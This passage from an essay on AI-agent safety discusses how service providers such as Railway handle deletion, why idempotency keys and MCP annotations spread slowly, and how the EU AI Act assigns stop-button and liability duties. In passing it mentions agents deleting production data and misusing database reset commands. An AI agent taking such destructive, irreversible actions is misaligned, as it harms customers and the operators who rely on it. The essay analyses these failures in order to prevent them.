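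Railway had therefore already built delayed deletion, and it knew that the API skipped the delay and that a customer had just lost data as a result. It changed the API only after Crane's post had spread widely. Two incidents at one company don't prove much, and Railway may have been planning the change anyway. But the first incident mainly hurt a customer, while the second also threatened Railway's reputation.

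The main obstacle was probably changing an interface that other people's programs rely on, not storage. Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment scripts had long depended on the API carrying out a request as soon as it arrived. If customers delete 1% of their stored data each day, keeping it for two more days adds about 2% to what the provider has to store. Idempotency keys take more work, because the service has to save a reply for every write and check each new request against the saved ones.

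Payment companies have built idempotency keys, probably because a double charge leaves them with refunds and complaints to handle. A company that runs a ticket system has less reason to care if an agent posts the same comment twice.

Competition may help. In July 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) advertised a new version of Prisma, a database tool, partly because it no longer has a reset command for an agent to misuse. This is a sales pitch, but it shows that at least one company expects safety to attract customers. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic take part in MCP's annotation group. They build both the software that runs agents and the services that agents call, so they would get back some of what they spend.

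Demand is divided, however. According to Model Context Protocol's post, some developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while some large companies want far more annotations than exist. About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode that GitHub offers for its tools. Harness makers also have little reason to support features that few services declare, and without that support, services have little reason to declare them.

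A large deployer could break this deadlock by refusing to buy services without keys or soft deletion. PocketOS was too small to do that. A regulator would be protecting PocketOS's customers, who lost the most on that Saturday and had no contract with Railway.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring kill-safety. Where appropriate, the people supervising a high-risk system must have a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The Act could well cover the recruiting agent with 17 queued actions, but it would not cover the agent buying office chairs.

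These duties fall on the company that supplies the AI system and on the one that uses it. A hotel or payment company whose service the agent calls usually has no such duty, even though it may be the only one that can supply a key or a fence. The Act does require a company that supplies tools or services for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the technical access and help the maker needs to comply. A maker could use this requirement to ask for fences or expiring holds. It is less clear whether the rule covers an outside website the agent happens to use.

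The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company relying on these rules should check which date applies to its system.

The law also has to settle who is responsible when a person approved the harmful step. In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues asked whether users should answer for approving an action that has no fallback. Holding the user responsible would be unfair if the approval prompt only said "Pause backups?", because the user couldn't tell that the backups would stay off if the agent died. The deployer chose the tool and could have found out. Blaming the user would also give providers and deployers less reason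 to build a fallback. But if the user was told that nothing would turn the backups on again if the agent died, and approved the action anyway, the user could reasonably share the responsibility.
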